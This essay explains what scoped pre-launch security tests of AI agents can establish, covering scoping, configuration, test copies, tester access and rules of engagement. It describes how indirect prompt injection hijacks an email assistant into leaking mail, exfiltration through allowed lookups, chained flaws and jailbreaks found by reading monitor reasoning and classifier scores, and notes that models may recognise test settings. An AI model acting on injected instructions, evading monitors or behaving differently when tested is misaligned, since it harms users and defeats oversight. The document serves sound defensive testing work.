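# What a scoped security test before launch can and cannot establish about an AI agent

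## What a security engagement is and how an AI agent changes it

A security engagement is a test in which people attack a product with its developer's permission. Both sides agree beforehand on what the testers may attack, for how long, and by what means. The most familiar kind is the penetration test, which companies and public bodies have bought for decades to check their networks, websites and software. Developers now order such tests for AI agents too. An agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks for a user by operating other software. It may read and send email, browse the web, or write and run code. An attacker who gains influence over an agent also gains some of the user's powers, so developers have good reason to have testers attack it first. How much a customer or a regulator may conclude from the result depends on how engagements work and on a few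 properties that set agents apart from ordinary software.

### How a penetration test runs

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a scheme called CHECK, under which approved firms test public bodies and critical infrastructure. The NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* defines a penetration test as a way of gaining assurance in a system's security by trying to breach it, "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-115, focuses on the testers' work. They mimic real attacks to find ways around a system's security features, and mostly look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single one would. The buyer hopes to gain assurance, which is easily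 confused with a list of ways into the system.

The client, who owns the product, usually hires an outside firm to test it. A statement of work sets out what the testers will examine, how many days they will spend, what they will charge, and what they will deliver. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of a standard by working penetration testers, warns clients against treating the test as a contest to see whether the tester can "hack" them. The test is meant to identify the risk to the business, so a sensible scope starts from the harm the client fears.

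The rules of engagement limit what testers may do. The template from Scarfone and colleagues covers the people involved, the hours and places of testing, the target systems, an "exclude list" of systems that nobody may touch, the activities the client allows, the handling of captured data, and when testing must stop. Both sides sign the document. Without their signatures, the same work would break the client's own policies, and often the law.

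Scarfone and colleagues divide the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Nobody touches the target during planning. In discovery, the testers map the target and compare what they find with known weaknesses. In the attack phase, they try to exploit those weaknesses. A successful exploit often exposes a part of the system they could not see before, so they return to discovery. They repeat these two phases until time runs out or they reach a limit, such as the point where one more step would do real damage. They report throughout, first in logs and status reports and then in a final report.

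Under the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024), the client must also hand over its architecture documents and any current vulnerability assessment, set up test accounts before the start date, name staff whom the testers can reach, and agree "a realistic amount of time". Engagements tend to last a week or two. *Under the Hoodie*, a survey of 206 engagements from 2019 and 2020 by the security company Rapid7, assumes an average of about eight to ten days. *How to do penetration tests*, from a UK ministry, advises using a separate environment that replicates the live service. When testers use a copy, what the results show about the live service depends partly on how closely the copy matches it.

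According to the UK government's *IT Health Check (ITHC) supporting guidance*, the final report should accurately describe each flaw, give a remedy and, where possible, a severity score, and set out the test's full scope and context. The client then makes repairs, and the testers may return for a retest to check whether the repairs worked. Scarfone and colleagues add that the testers can verify the repairs only if they repeat the original test exactly.

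In *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, Knowles, Baron and McGarr studied the industry that sells these services and found that market failures at the start and end of engagements left clients with "ambiguous and inconsistent services". They saw less need to standardise the hacking itself. The problems they found are awkward for anyone who relies on a test second-hand, because such readers usually see only the scope, set at the start, and the report, written at the end.

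In a hypothetical engagement, two testers have ten working days to attack an assistant that reads and sends email for its user.

### Scans, red teams, benchmarks and capability tests

A vulnerability scan is mostly automatic. Software inspects the machines on a network and matches what it finds against a database of known flaws. Scans are quick, but Scarfone and colleagues explain that a scanner rates each flaw in isolation, so it misses the serious flaw that several minor ones can add up to. Scanners also raise many false alarms. A penetration tester checks whether a suspected flaw is real by trying to exploit it.

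A red team plays the adversary to test an organisation's defences, plans and assumptions. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red ones for the enemy. In computer security, a red team often pursues one objective, such as reaching a particular database, and learns whether the defenders notice. The covert testing that Scarfone and colleagues describe is similar. Senior management knows about the test but the IT staff do not, and the testers set out to show how much damage an intruder could do. They normally get in through the most rudimentary weakness they can find, and then have little reason to look for others.

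AI developers use the term "red teaming" much more loosely. Majumdar and colleagues' working definition is structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration, which would cover nearly any penetration test of an agent. They also complain that most of the effort goes into the model and neglects the product around it. A company that says it has "red-teamed" its email assistant may therefore never have sent the assistant a hostile email.

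A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or attacks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers run the same way on many systems to compare them. For security, this sameness is also a weakness, because a capable attacker is adaptive and changes the attack based on how the particular system responds.

In a penetration test of an agent, the user is normally the victim, whereas a test of dangerous capabilities examines what a model could help a malicious user do, or could do by itself. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such results are little evidence about hijacking, because a model too weak to help anyone make a weapon may still be hijacked into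 forwarding a user's inbox to a stranger.

### What the buyer of a conventional test gets

*What is a penetration test?* (lesley2224, 2023), a post for a regional cyber resilience centre in England, says that a well-scoped test can give confidence that the products and controls tested are configured according to good practice and had no common or publicly known vulnerabilities at the time. That confidence does not extend to untested components, later dates, or flaws that are neither common nor publicly known.

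Scarfone and colleagues explain that testing does not provide a comprehensive evaluation, and that its scope is often narrow because resources, especially time, are limited. Attackers can take as long as they need and use techniques that clients forbid testers to use for fear of an outage. A test therefore covers the system only as it was at the time of testing. Even then the coverage is partial, because testing is less likely than a review of documents and settings to find weaknesses in policy and configuration. They recommend that organisations combine the two.

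The NCSC likens a penetration test to a health check that finds high blood pressure in time to treat it. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, an entry on a website for software testers, likens it to a financial audit, in which outsiders check that the processes a finance team uses to track money every day are sound. On that view, nobody should use a penetration test as the primary way of finding flaws. The audit is the better comparison for a test before launch. It is also the more demanding one, because an audit is of little use to a firm that keeps no books. A developer that has done hardly any attack testing of its own and then buys ten days of it from outsiders gets a short search for flaws rather than a check on its own processes.

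Launch pressure can spoil even that. SANS's *What's the point of application pen testing?* describes a situation where everyone wants the box ticked, so the development team tells the testers as little as it can, and they have to work "black box", without inside knowledge. It concludes that passing such a time-limited test a few weeks before launch "doesn't mean much".

### The parts of an agent, and one attack

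There is no settled definition of an AI agent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, treats an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user.

The email assistant is built around a model, which takes in text and produces text. The system prompt is standing text in which the developer sets out the assistant's job and its limits. Tools are functions the model can call to search the mailbox, open a message or send one. Permissions determine what those tools can reach, such as one mailbox but no shared files. Memory holds notes from earlier sessions. Safeguards include filters that look for hostile text, screens that ask the user to confirm an action, and hard limits in ordinary code. A program called the harness connects these parts. It assembles the model's input, receives its output,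 and runs a tool when the output calls for one. The exact combination of these parts on a given day is the configuration, and a test result applies to the configuration that was tested.

The characteristic attack on such a product is indirect prompt injection, also called agent hijacking. An attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile text. The Frontier Model Forum uses the example of an email agent, where the attack might run as follows.

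The attacker sends the user an email. Most of it looks ordinary, but part of the text, perhaps invisible on the screen, is an instruction for the assistant. The next morning, the user asks the assistant to summarize the new mail. The harness fetches the messages and puts their text in the model's input, along with the system prompt and the user's request. The model receives all of this as one sequence of text, and nothing in it reliably separates what the user wants from what a stranger wrote. If the attack works, the model outputs a call to the search tool to find sensitive messages. The harness runs the search with the user's permissions and returns the results to the model. The model then outputs a call to send those messages to the attacker's address, and the user still receives the summary they asked for.

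Nothing crashed, and the attacker didn't need a password. The Frontier Model Forum uses practitioners' term "lethal trifecta" for the conditions that make the theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of them stops this attack but makes the assistant less useful, for example by preventing it from writing to new people. If the harness saves the hostile instruction to memory as a note, the instruction can take effect in a later session, when nobody is looking at the original email and the test may be over.

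### Where agents differ from ordinary software

A given version of a web server normally responds the same way each time it receives the same attack. Race conditions, which Scarfone and colleagues list, are an exception because an attacker can exploit them only at the right instant. A language model's response normally depends on chance. Products commonly have the model draw each next piece of text at random from weighted candidates, so the same email can have no effect on the first attempt and hijack the assistant on the second. The Frontier Model Forum describes the failures of models and harnesses as probabilistic, hard to predict, and of a sort that traditional security approaches did not anticipate. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that an attack does not work, and testers who list an attack as "blocked" should state how many times they tried it.

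The input is also natural language. The closest conventional attack to prompt injection is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and a careless application passes them on to the database. Programmers know how to stop this because database commands have a strict grammar and software can keep them separate from data. An instruction to an email assistant can be any sentence in any language, spread across several messages or disguised as a calendar notice, so no list of forbidden strings can cover every case. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many agent security issues still lack standardised benchmarks or adversarial testing methods, so the usual assurance about "publicly known vulnerabilities" has less to refer to. In ten days, two testers can work through a recognised checklist for a conventional system, but on the email assistant they can test only the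 attacks they think of.

The model's provider can also change the model after the test. Ordinary software changes too, and Scarfone and colleagues recommend testing an application again after significant patches and updates. But a company that sells an email assistant may rent the model from another company, which can alter the model or its filters while the assistant's own code stays the same. The Frontier Model Forum spreads responsibility for security across model developers, deployers, tool providers, third parties and users, each of whom controls different layers, so one party's changes can make another party's test results out of date.

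Bengio and colleagues raise a related worry that applies even without an update. It has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned with tests of what models can do, and it is less clear how much this matters for an injection test. Still, a test mailbox full of obviously invented people could help a model recognize the test, and testers can avoid that risk.

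### Existence, rate and absence

An existence claim is a claim that a particular attack works, for example that a given text, sent to a given configuration, made the assistant forward a private message to an outside address. One success proves it. The testers need a record that would persuade somebody who was not there, and this record matters more than it would for ordinary software because a replay may fail by chance. Scarfone and colleagues advise testers who keep an activity log to note at least the date and time, the tester, the systems at both ends, the tool and the command. For an agent, the log also needs the model version, the system prompt, the permissions, and the full input and output. It has to establish that the message was actually sent, because a model can write "I have sent it" without calling any tool. It should also include any inside knowledge the testers started with,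 since an outside attacker might lack it.

A rate claim is a claim about how often an attack works under stated conditions. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of scenarios after a stated number of attempts, in which an attack reaches its goal. The choice of denominator can change the result a lot. Suppose the two testers write 20 scenarios and try each one five times, and 12 of the 100 attempts succeed, spread over six scenarios. The success rate is 12% by attempt and 30% by scenario, and both figures are correct. A usable rate therefore comes with its denominator, the number of tries, the definition of success, the configuration, and an account of how the testers picked their attacks. Even then, it does not predict how often users will come to harm, because real attackers will choose their own attacks and keep the ones that work.

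An absence claim is a claim that no attack of a given kind works. It is the claim customers would most like to hear and the one attack testing is least able to support. The security specialist Marcus Ranum says in ITPro's *Penetration testing* that nobody can prove by such a test that a system is secure; "you can only prove that it's vulnerable". A null result, in which the testers found no successful attack, is evidence about the attacks they tried. How much it shows about other attacks depends on the testers' effort and on statistics.

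The product's design can provide better evidence that a weakness is absent. Suppose ordinary code in the email assistant's sending tool blocks every address outside a user-approved list. No wording in an email can then make the tool send a message to any other address, whatever the model produces. Testers can support this claim by reading the code and checking that all outgoing mail passes through it. The Frontier Model Forum calls such controls deterministic and contrasts them with probabilistic controls such as classifiers, which can reduce an attacker's success rate. Its most ambitious example is CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into a small restricted program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that untrusted text cannot take over the commands unnoticed.

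A claim of this sort covers only what the control behind it prevents. The list of approved addresses doesn't prevent data theft if the assistant can also open web links, because an attacker can have it fetch a URL that contains the stolen text. Nor does the list stop an injected instruction from making the assistant delete mail or falsify the summary that the user reads. The testers may have good grounds for writing that no email can make this assistant send mail to an unapproved address, but that doesn't justify writing that it is safe from prompt injection.

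## Choosing what is tested: components, versions and access

Before a security test begins, the client and the testers agree which parts of the agent can be attacked, which version will be tested, and how much the testers will be told about how it works. These choices determine much of what the test can show. Any of them can prevent the testers from finding an attack that would work in practice, and people who see only the results will have no way of noticing.

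To scope a test of an agent, the client, ideally with the testers' help, maps where untrusted content gets in, what private data the agent can reach, and what the agent can do. The client also decides which harmful outcomes matter to it, sets a fixed configuration for the test, and lists what the test leaves out, with a reason for each exclusion.

### Mapping the agent and choosing the harms

The security company Trail of Bits attacked several web browsers with built-in agents. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* sorts the paths that data took into four kinds, a classification that suits most agents. Untrusted content comes in from sources such as a web page or a PDF. Private data comes in from sites where the user has logged in. Data goes out through any tool that can make a web request. The agent can also use what it has read to change things on the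 user's side, such as logging the user into an account or adding to the browsing history.

A single path often does modest harm. An attacker who can only get untrusted content to the agent can make it tell the user something false. If the agent can also send data out, the attacker can obtain the conversation. Adding access to the user's logged-in sites completes the "lethal trifecta" of untrusted content, private data and a way to send that data out. Testers who examine components one at a time may therefore miss a leak that depends on several of them together, so the map of components also needs to record the paths between them.

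Developers can easily overlook some of the ways data can leave an agent. Even where guardrails limited which sites the agent could contact, Trail of Bits got data out by hiding it in address lookups and web searches that the guardrails allowed. The developer of an email assistant might list the sending tool as the only way out and forget that calendar invitations also carry text to other people.

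The choice of harms narrows a test further. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company's public account of the system's tests and safeguards, covers a product that browses the web, runs code and reads accounts the user has connected. According to the card, a prompt injection could make the agent send private data to an attacker, take an action the user didn't intend, or give the user a wrong answer. OpenAI and several cybersecurity organisations did the human red teaming for prompt injection, which focused on techniques that could steal data. That priority is defensible because nobody can recall stolen data, but it leaves less evidence about whether an attacker could make the agent buy the wrong thing or misreport a web page.

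### The example engagement's scope table

Suppose a map of the email assistant in the hypothetical engagement shows six channels through which an attacker's text can reach it. The four obvious ones are the body of an email, an attachment, a web page the assistant opens from a link, and a note in its memory. The fifth is a file in the user's cloud drive, which the assistant reads through a connector (a user-authorised link to another company's service). The sixth is the assistant's own web application, where a crafted link might open a session with the attacker's text already in it.

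The client picks five harmful outcomes, which gives 30 combinations. It then proposes to exclude memory, connectors, outside web pages and the web application. In the table, "open" marks a combination that testers could still examine with all four exclusions. Every other cell gives the exclusion that would remove that combination from the test.

| Where the attacker's text enters | Private data reaches the attacker | Assistant sends a message in the user's name | Assistant deletes or alters mail | Assistant misleads the user | Attacker's instruction persists into later sessions |
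|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of an email | open | open | open | open | memory |
| Attachment | open | open | open | open | memory |
| Web page opened from a link | web pages | web pages | web pages | web pages | web pages, memory |
| File in a connected cloud drive | connectors | connectors | connectors | connectors | connectors, memory |
| Note in the assistant's memory | memory | memory | memory | memory | memory |
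| Link into the web application | web application | web application | web application | web application | web application |

Excluding memory removes nine of the 30 combinations from the test, and each of the other three exclusions removes five. Two combinations are counted twice, so the four exclusions remove 22 in total. The combination in the last cell of the bottom row does not depend on memory, because a flaw in the web application could change the user's saved settings. The eight remaining combinations all start from the body of an email or an attachment, but the client could still truthfully say that outside experts had tested its email assistant.

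A narrower scope allows more time for each test. Two testers working for ten days have 20 working days in total, or about five hours for each of 30 combinations, compared with two and a half days for each of eight. A client that wants depth may be better off choosing the eight, provided it tells readers about the other 22. The fraction left out, 22 of 30, does not measure the untested risk, because some combinations are far more likely or more harmful than others. The table also lists each attack under a single channel, although a capable attacker may use two.

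### What the usual exclusions take away

Clients exclude third-party services because they cannot authorise anyone to attack another company's computers. That justifies leaving the other company's servers out of the test, but not the content on them. Trail of Bits stole information from an Instagram account without breaking into Instagram, by sending the account a direct message that the agent read when the user asked for a summary. The same approach could work on any site that displays what other people write. In the example engagement, the testers can put up their own web page, which brings four of the five cells in the "web page" row back into scope with almost no extra work. The fifth, persistence into later sessions, stays empty until the client also lets the testers use memory.

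Clients may leave the web application out of an agent's security test, because the application often has its own test and they see little point in paying for it twice. Testing the two separately could easily miss the attack described in *AgentForger Part 1*, by the security company Zenity Labs. It found that a link to the ordinary ChatGPT website could open the site's tool for building agents and submit text contained in the link. If a logged-in user clicked the link, the tool would create an agent to the attacker's design. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, the attack connected the services the user had already authorised, turned off requests for approval, and started the agent. A scheduler could then keep running it.

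The attack needed at least one connector, such as Outlook or Google Drive. No new consent screen appeared, because the user had already consented. Testers could not have run the attack if connectors had been out of scope, and they would have had no reason to examine the link if the web application had been out of scope. SecurityWeek dates the disclosure to 4 June 2026 and the fix to 8 June.

Whether a test needs to cover memory depends on whether the product has it turned on. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a researcher's summary of a talk on attacks against several assistants, describes a compromise of ChatGPT that gave the attacker control of the current conversation and "any future conversation". A test in which every session starts with an empty memory would show only control of the current conversation. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent with memory disabled to stop injected instructions from stealing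 data stored there, so a test of that product without memory would have matched what users got. But OpenAI added that it might revisit the decision, and once a developer turns memory on, a test that excludes it no longer matches the product.

The reason given for each exclusion should be specific enough for a later reader to know when the test result no longer applies. From "Memory: off at launch, test before switching on", a reader can tell that the result stops applying once memory is switched on, which they couldn't tell from "Memory: out of scope".

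Some components go untested because nobody thinks of them. Trail of Bits notes that many browsers with built-in agents run on versions of Chromium, the open-source code behind Google Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches. An attacker could use an injected instruction to steer the agent to a page that exploits an unpatched flaw. This would give the attacker control of the whole browser, a risk that a test of the agent's replies could not reveal.

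### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account. Early access to the product helped CAISI's team understand how the system fitted together. The team, which had expertise in cybersecurity and AI agent security, later attacked the released system.

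It found two previously unknown, conventional security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

CAISI first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker because other security measures in the product blocked their use. It later found that combining the flaws with agent hijacking bypassed those measures. The combined attack also bypassed several AI-based protections and worked about half the time. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. CAISI reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

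Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, whose product had the flaws. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the early misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers, whereas OpenAI attributes it to CAISI. OpenAI's post is the more direct source, and which team made the misjudgement hardly matters for scoping. The success rate shows that the attack was practical but little more, because OpenAI gives neither the number of attempts nor the conditions.

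If OpenAI had instead bought separate tests of the software and the AI, the software testers, with the model out of scope, could have found both flaws and concluded, as CAISI first did, that nobody could exploit them. Their report would probably have listed the flaws near the bottom. The AI testers might have hijacked the agent, but they could not have gone on to gain remote control without the software flaws. Both reports could have been accurate, but neither would have described the full attack. A careful reader might have connected the findings, though CAISI's specialists had both and still missed the connection at first.

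Much of the field divides the work this way. In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for information on the security of AI agents through a notice in the Federal Register (2026). It mentioned risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in authentication, but set them aside to concentrate on risks specific to AI. That scope is reasonable for a consultation, but a client that used it for a test would have excluded half of CAISI's own attack.

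One scope can cover both software and AI flaws without every tester being expert in both. The client can have the software and AI testers share their findings as they go, even those that look harmless, and reserve time near the end to combine them.

### Fixing the configuration

Developers keep changing a product until launch, and often the safeguards change most, because the testers keep breaking them. The testers need to record the configuration in writing at the start and check it against that record at the end. If something has to change during the test, they should log the date and keep separate results for before and after the change.

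A test in April 2026 lost much of its value because the testers did not have a usable final version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, attacked the model's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block across many forbidden requests. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI for checking had a configuration issue, so UK AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

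OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked every high-severity cyber jailbreak that outside red teamers had found and verified in separate campaigns. This is useful evidence about those attacks, but it does not show whether the version released to the public would block the attack UK AISI had found, or a successor to it, because UK AISI never got to try either on that version.

A test may cover only part of the agreed version. OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT Agent's model resisted hostile instructions on web pages. The model resisted 99.5% of the time on synthetic examples in a text browser, and 95% of the time on scenarios drawn from red teaming in a visual browser, where the agent works from the page as a person would see it. When the attack required the agent to fetch sensitive information before leaking it, the model resisted only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for an earlier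 OpenAI agent.

Those figures describe the model without the full set of protections around it. The product also had monitors, requests for confirmation, and a mode that paused the agent when the user stopped watching. The figures therefore don't show that one attack in three would have succeeded against a real user, or that the product's resistance to prompt injection was 99.5%. A test of the whole product could have come out well above or below 67%, depending on how often the other protections caught what the model missed and how hard the attackers worked to get past them.

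The configuration also depends on how a customer reaches the model. For GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, OpenAI runs a monitor that looks for signs that the agent is acting outside its user's instructions. The monitor covers ChatGPT, the coding product Codex and the Responses API, one of the interfaces that outside developers use, but not the older Chat Completions API. Some requests through the Responses API get monitoring but no automatic pause, because the system cannot link them into one conversation. A company that builds an agent on one interface therefore cannot assume that the result of a test on another applies to its agent.

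### Test copies and the live product

Clients have good reasons to keep testers away from the live system. *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains that a production agent that falls for a test attack will actually send the email or call the tool. It may also store the attack in memory, where it can affect real users after the test ends. AWS recommends testing a copy with its own memory, credentials, tool connections and permissions, and network rules that keep it away from live resources. The copy can use a mock service where the test does not need a real outside one.

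Mock services need the most thought because they can make the assistant look more or less vulnerable than it would be on the live system. In the example engagement, a mock mail server might accept whatever the assistant sends, so a "successful" theft shows only that the assistant called the tool with the attacker's address. An outgoing filter on the live system might have stopped the message. A mock cloud drive can instead understate the risk. If it returns tidy sample files, a hostile file is easier to spot, and it may lack the old sharing settings that let strangers put files into real drives.

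The client can avoid much of this by using real services with accounts that belong to the testers, so that the assistant sends real mail through the real filters from one test account to another. Where that is impossible, the report should list each mock beside the outcomes it affects. The client will also want to confirm that the test is isolated from real users' accounts before any attack begins. The Decoder reports that the "Preview Mode" in ChatGPT's agent builder ran a new agent against the user's real connected accounts. A tester who trusted the name would have sent real mail. A harmless trial message at the start would have revealed the problem.

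AWS asks for a copy that behaves enough like production for the findings to be valid, but nobody can confirm that from the copy alone. Once the product is live, testers can repeat some of the attacks from their own accounts, including some that failed earlier. CAISI did something similar, using early access to learn the system and then attacking the released version.

### How much the testers know

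People who evaluate AI models usually classify access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses "black-box" for access that lets testers send inputs and see outputs, and "grey-box" for access that also gives them a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes white-box access as adding the model's architecture and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It puts source code, documentation, logs, and models trained to comply with harmful requests in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access.

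For an agent, that last category may well be the most valuable, because testers can do a great deal with the harness code and filter rules without seeing the model's weights. The labels also don't have fixed meanings. OpenAI has used "grey box" for access to a monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policies, rather than access to the model's internals. A report is therefore clearer if it lists what the testers received.

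OpenAI gave UK AISI generous access when the two worked together between May and August 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse. In that kind of misuse the attacker is the user, so the findings are not evidence about hijacking. OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguards, models with certain guardrails removed, and internal guidance on what counted as misuse. Testers could read the monitoring models' chain of thought, the text in which those models work through a decision. OpenAI also switched off selected protections so that testers could attack one layer at a time, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

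The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI tested it again. Early rounds used o3, an older OpenAI model, with an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds, UK AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. By the end of the summer, UK AISI had written more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described configuration gaps that let malicious content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Testing the product from end to end was especially useful for finding these gaps.

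Other testers had less to work with. Before launch, OpenAI gave 16 red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety a version of ChatGPT Agent's ordinary web interface. They made 179 submissions, and 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI patched these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, which bypassed some layers of defence but not all.

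These results cannot show how much each of UK AISI's advantages contributed to the difference. Besides its access, UK AISI had months rather than weeks, started on older safeguards, and built on each round in the next.

Access can show testers why an attack failed. An outsider may see only a refusal, without knowing which layer caused it or why, but a tester who can read the monitor's reasoning can see what gave the attack away and change it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. Anthropic gave testers versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, so they could develop an attack on the easiest and refine it against the harder ones. It also gave them the scores from its classifiers, the filters that judge whether text is harmful. A tester can use these scores to tell that a failed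 attempt came closer than the last one. One of the resulting attacks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw.

AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also says that the work needed in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Testing from outside is also slow. *Expanding External Access* says that limits on how fast testers can query a model may keep them from collecting enough results for statistical significance. A client that mainly wants to find and fix flaws in ten days has little reason to withhold details of the system from the testers.

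The same help makes the results a poor guide to how hard an attack would be for an outsider. For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours, and expected to find more. The testers were experts who could read the monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live labels from the classifiers. An outsider might need days or months, and the test did not measure how long.

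The client also cannot dismiss such findings just because a real attacker would lack the testers' access. That access makes an attack easier to discover, but someone who later obtains the finished attack may be able to use it from an ordinary account. Testers can check this by replaying each successful attack through the public product with every safeguard on.

Account bans further complicate the estimate. OpenAI says that by the end of the 2025 work, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. When OpenAI ran two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process, its staff reviewed and banned every red teamer active in that period. This is decent evidence about attackers who work openly from one account, but weaker evidence about those who spread their attempts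 over many.

A failure to break in is more informative when testers have privileged access, because they have more help. Four private organisations tested the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra through an interface that showed them which stage had blocked an attempt, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. But OpenAI, searching with access to the model's chain of thought and internal safeguard policies, found additional jailbreaks that helped with developing exploits, and it put mitigations in place.

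The example engagement can provide a little of both kinds of evidence. The two testers could spend their first two days with only an ordinary account, then receive the code, the filter scores and the architecture documents for the remaining eight. The restricted days have to come first because the testers cannot forget what they have read. Two days is too short to learn much about what a patient outsider could do, but it would show whether someone new to the assistant can compromise it quickly.

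## How the client's rules and instructions shape the findings

After the client and the testers agree on what the test covers, the client still decides how the testers may carry it out, what counts as a successful attack, who pays, and who may publish the results. Nearly all of the client's rules have a good reason, but most also keep some kind of attack out of the final report. Readers who haven't seen the rules can't tell an attack that failed from one the client didn't allow.

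### Limits on what testers may do

Clients usually forbid testers to take a service down, delete data or alter records, to prevent real damage. With an agent, such a ban can keep a whole class of harm out of the findings. If testers may not delete anything, they can show that a hostile email makes the assistant propose emptying the user's mailbox, but not whether a later check would stop the deletion. Letting testers delete mail in a mailbox of their own easily solves this, so the ban only needs to cover accounts that somebody depends on.

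Bans on kinds of attack are harder to get right. Clients often rule out social engineering, or deceiving people, because the people deceived never agreed to take part. But an attack on an assistant may need its user to take a small step, such as approving an action on a confirmation screen. A hostile email might make the assistant describe a theft as a routine backup so that the user clicks "yes". Testers who take the ban literally will stop at that screen and record that it blocked the attack. A member of the client's staff who has agreed beforehand could play the user, but someone who knows about the test will probably read the screen more carefully than a real customer would.

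Rules about which accounts and data testers may use protect real people's mail, and privacy law may require them. But they also keep testers from finding attacks that rely on the old material that builds up in a real mailbox. A mailbox that the client filled last week contains no scanned passport from nine years ago and no forgotten rule that forwards mail to an old employer. Clients also tell testers what to do with any passwords or access tokens they find. Forbidding their use keeps testers out of strangers' accounts, but it also prevents them from learning how much further a real attacker could get. The client can address this by planting a few credentials of its own for the testers to find and use.

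Stop conditions cut attacks short in a similar way. If the testers must stop and report as soon as the assistant reveals private data, the client hears about the flaw quickly and the data spreads no further. But the client doesn't learn whether an attacker could have gone on to write to the user's colleagues. A better rule is for the testers to pause while a named person at the client decides whether they continue.

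### What counts as a finding

The client could count an attempt to steal data from the email assistant as a success when the assistant calls its sending tool with the attacker's address, when a message arrives at that address, or only when the message contains a secret that the client planted. A strict definition keeps odd but harmless behavior out of the report, but it also excludes partial attacks, some of which could form part of a full attack. For example, the two software flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent looked useless to an attacker until the team combined them with hijacking.

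The client often makes the final decision on whether a result meets the definition. For instance, 16 biosafety submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds, and OpenAI either patched each one or ruled it allowable. It may have been right every time, but readers would need the number in each group to know how many submissions the review removed.

Severity ratings exist so that developers fix the worst flaws first. Lower-rated flaws stay hidden when the client shows outsiders only the top-rated findings, or when the contract has testers leave out anything below "medium". Scales made for ordinary software tend to give an attack a lower rating if it works unreliably or needs the user to do something. An injected email that succeeds one time in ten, and only after the user has asked for a summary, gets a lower rating for both reasons, even though an attacker can send ten emails and people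 buy the assistant to get such summaries.

### Who picks, pays and publishes

The developer normally chooses and pays the testers. It can choose them for their knowledge of the technology, but also because they have been easy to work with. A firm that hopes for next year's contract has some reason not to dispute a narrow scope or a downgraded finding. It is hard to know how often this biases a report, because a biased report looks much like any other.

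One criticism of in-house testing is that teams favour the developer's own categories of harm over those that users might name. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) propose public exercises as a remedy. One of these, run with NIST in 2024, was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people, although participants still worked within three set scenarios, such as getting a meal planner to give harmful advice about food. In a second exercise, testers attacked office software under six categories of risk and also assessed how useful the categories were. Commercial clients could adapt that idea cheaply by asking their testers to list the attacks they wanted to try but the rules prohibited.

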